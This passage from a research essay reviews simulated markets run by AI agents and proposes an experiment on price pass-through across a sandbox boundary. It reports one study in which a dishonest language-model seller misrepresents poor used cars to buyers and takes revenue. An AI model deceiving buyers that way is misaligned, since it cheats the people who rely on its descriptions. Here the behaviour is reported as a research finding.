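Cutting the middle region's trees to a tenth also produced two very different prices on the map without walls, even though every agent could walk from one region to the other. No agent became a merchant, which may have been the right choice, since Johanson and colleagues could not establish that reselling would have earned more than growing fruit. Even where reselling was profitable, some agents discovered it late in training or not at all. Trade almost disappeared when the agents faced no penalty for going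 hungry, probably because they grew and ate what they liked best and had little left to offer.

In another test, Johanson and colleagues added a marketplace that would always exchange three bananas for an apple, or the reverse, and moved it step by step away from the trees so that its fixed price became harder to reach. While it was among the trees, the agents used its price even when they traded with one another. When it was far away in a barren area, some still travelled there to sell apples for three bananas, but elsewhere an apple traded for one banana. The marketplace kept its influence over a considerable distance and then lost it quickly, as a no-arbitrage band would imply.

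### Markets run by language models

Learning agents in a simulated fruit world need hundreds of millions of steps of practice. Language models already know what arbitrage is from their training text, but the markets researchers have built for them give them little chance to practice it.

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a market in which five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same good for a year. The firms bought stock from a supplier at a fixed price and saw some of their rivals' prices from the day before. Simple programmed consumers compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. When each consumer compared three firms, 87 percent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 percent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, mostly after undercutting one another below cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. These figures come from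 three runs per setting.

Firms in this market compared prices closely, and more comparison made the outcome worse. When consumers could see all five firms, most firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all the firms had instructions to keep prices above cost.

A firm that sells below the supplier's price also creates a price gap. If the supplier charges $1.00 and one firm charges $0.90, other firms would gain by restocking from that firm until its underpriced goods ran out. The rules prevented this by letting firms buy only from the supplier and barring consumers from reselling.

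In a second market, language models bought used cars described by their sellers, and each buyer saw only a sample of the listings. When one dishonest seller ran nine of the 12 seller accounts, it took 10 to 17 percent of the revenue by selling poor cars as better ones. Its accounts' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' ratings stayed almost perfect, but buyers did not use the difference consistently. An agent with the same weakness could mistake a poor car for an underpriced good one and resell it in another market at a loss.

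In Microsoft's simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), assistants acting for customers look for restaurants and building contractors, and agents acting for businesses answer them. Agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. Assistants can ask several businesses for offers, but every model tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A business that answered quickly could probably charge more than its rivals and keep its customers, so price gaps could survive even though agents are able to compare offers. Results also got much worse as the market grew. The simulation has only one marketplace, and agents have no way to resell what they buy.

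A trial with real money came closer to trade between separate markets. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude could look up products online, order stock and set prices. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claude did not act on the $85 gap and replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold some items for less than it had paid. The trial covered one shop and a model that is now old, and Anthropic later reported better results with newer models.

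### An experiment on pass-through

None of the studies described here both lets agents trade across a sandbox boundary and measures pass-through. The fruit marketplace comes closest, but its price was fixed, so the agents could not change it. The twin-share experiments measured price gaps but did not raise demand in one market to see whether the other responded.

The missing experiment needs two venues that trade the same compute credit, for example a sandbox for AI agents and an outside venue where people trade for real money. The researcher would give each buyer a private list of what each additional credit is worth to them, and each seller a list of costs. These lists determine the price each venue would reach alone, which might be $10 in the sandbox and $8 outside. The researcher can also choose the lists so that both prices respond equally to trade. Moving a credit between venues would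 cost $0.50 plus a levy.

Most traders could use only their own venue. The researcher would vary how many agents could cross between venues, each pursuing its own profit, and set the levy at zero, $1 or $3. Once prices had settled, the researcher would raise the sandbox buyers' values enough that, without trade between the venues, the price there would rise from $10 to $14. If the crossing agents behaved like the Cournot competitors in the theory, the results would be as follows.

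| Crossing agents | Gap before the shock with no levy, $1 and $3 | Rise in outside price with no levy, $1 and $3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00, $2.00, $2.00 | $0, $0, $0 |
| 1 | $1.25, $1.75, $2.00 | $1.00, $1.00, $0.63 |
| 2 | $1.00, $1.67, $2.00 | $1.33, $1.33, $0.83 |
| 9 | $0.65, $1.55, $2.00 | $1.80, $1.80, $1.13 |

The $1 levy is the strongest test of the band model. If the outside price rose less with the levy than without it, the model would be missing something about how agents respond to costs.

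The shock has to be large because laboratory prices are noisy. Students in the riskless twin-share markets left price gaps averaging 16 percent, or about $1.30 on an $8 credit.

The sessions without crossing agents would show whether prices move together for some other reason. For example, if the same AI model ran traders in both venues, they might all raise their bids after reading the same announcement. Using human traders in the outside venue would reduce this problem but add the noise of human trading.

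The researcher would need to record how many agents crossed between markets as well as how many could, since agents in the fruit world and the shopkeeper in San Francisco left alone price gaps they could reach. The researcher could also usefully compare nine copies of one agent working for a single owner with nine agents working for separate owners, since in theory the copies would act as one trader. Sessions would need many rounds to give rivals time to learn to hold back.

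A cheaper version could use a public market, such as hourly rental of graphics processors, as the outside venue. It would measure how outside price changes affect prices in the sandbox, but not the reverse, because a few agents would buy too little to move the public price.
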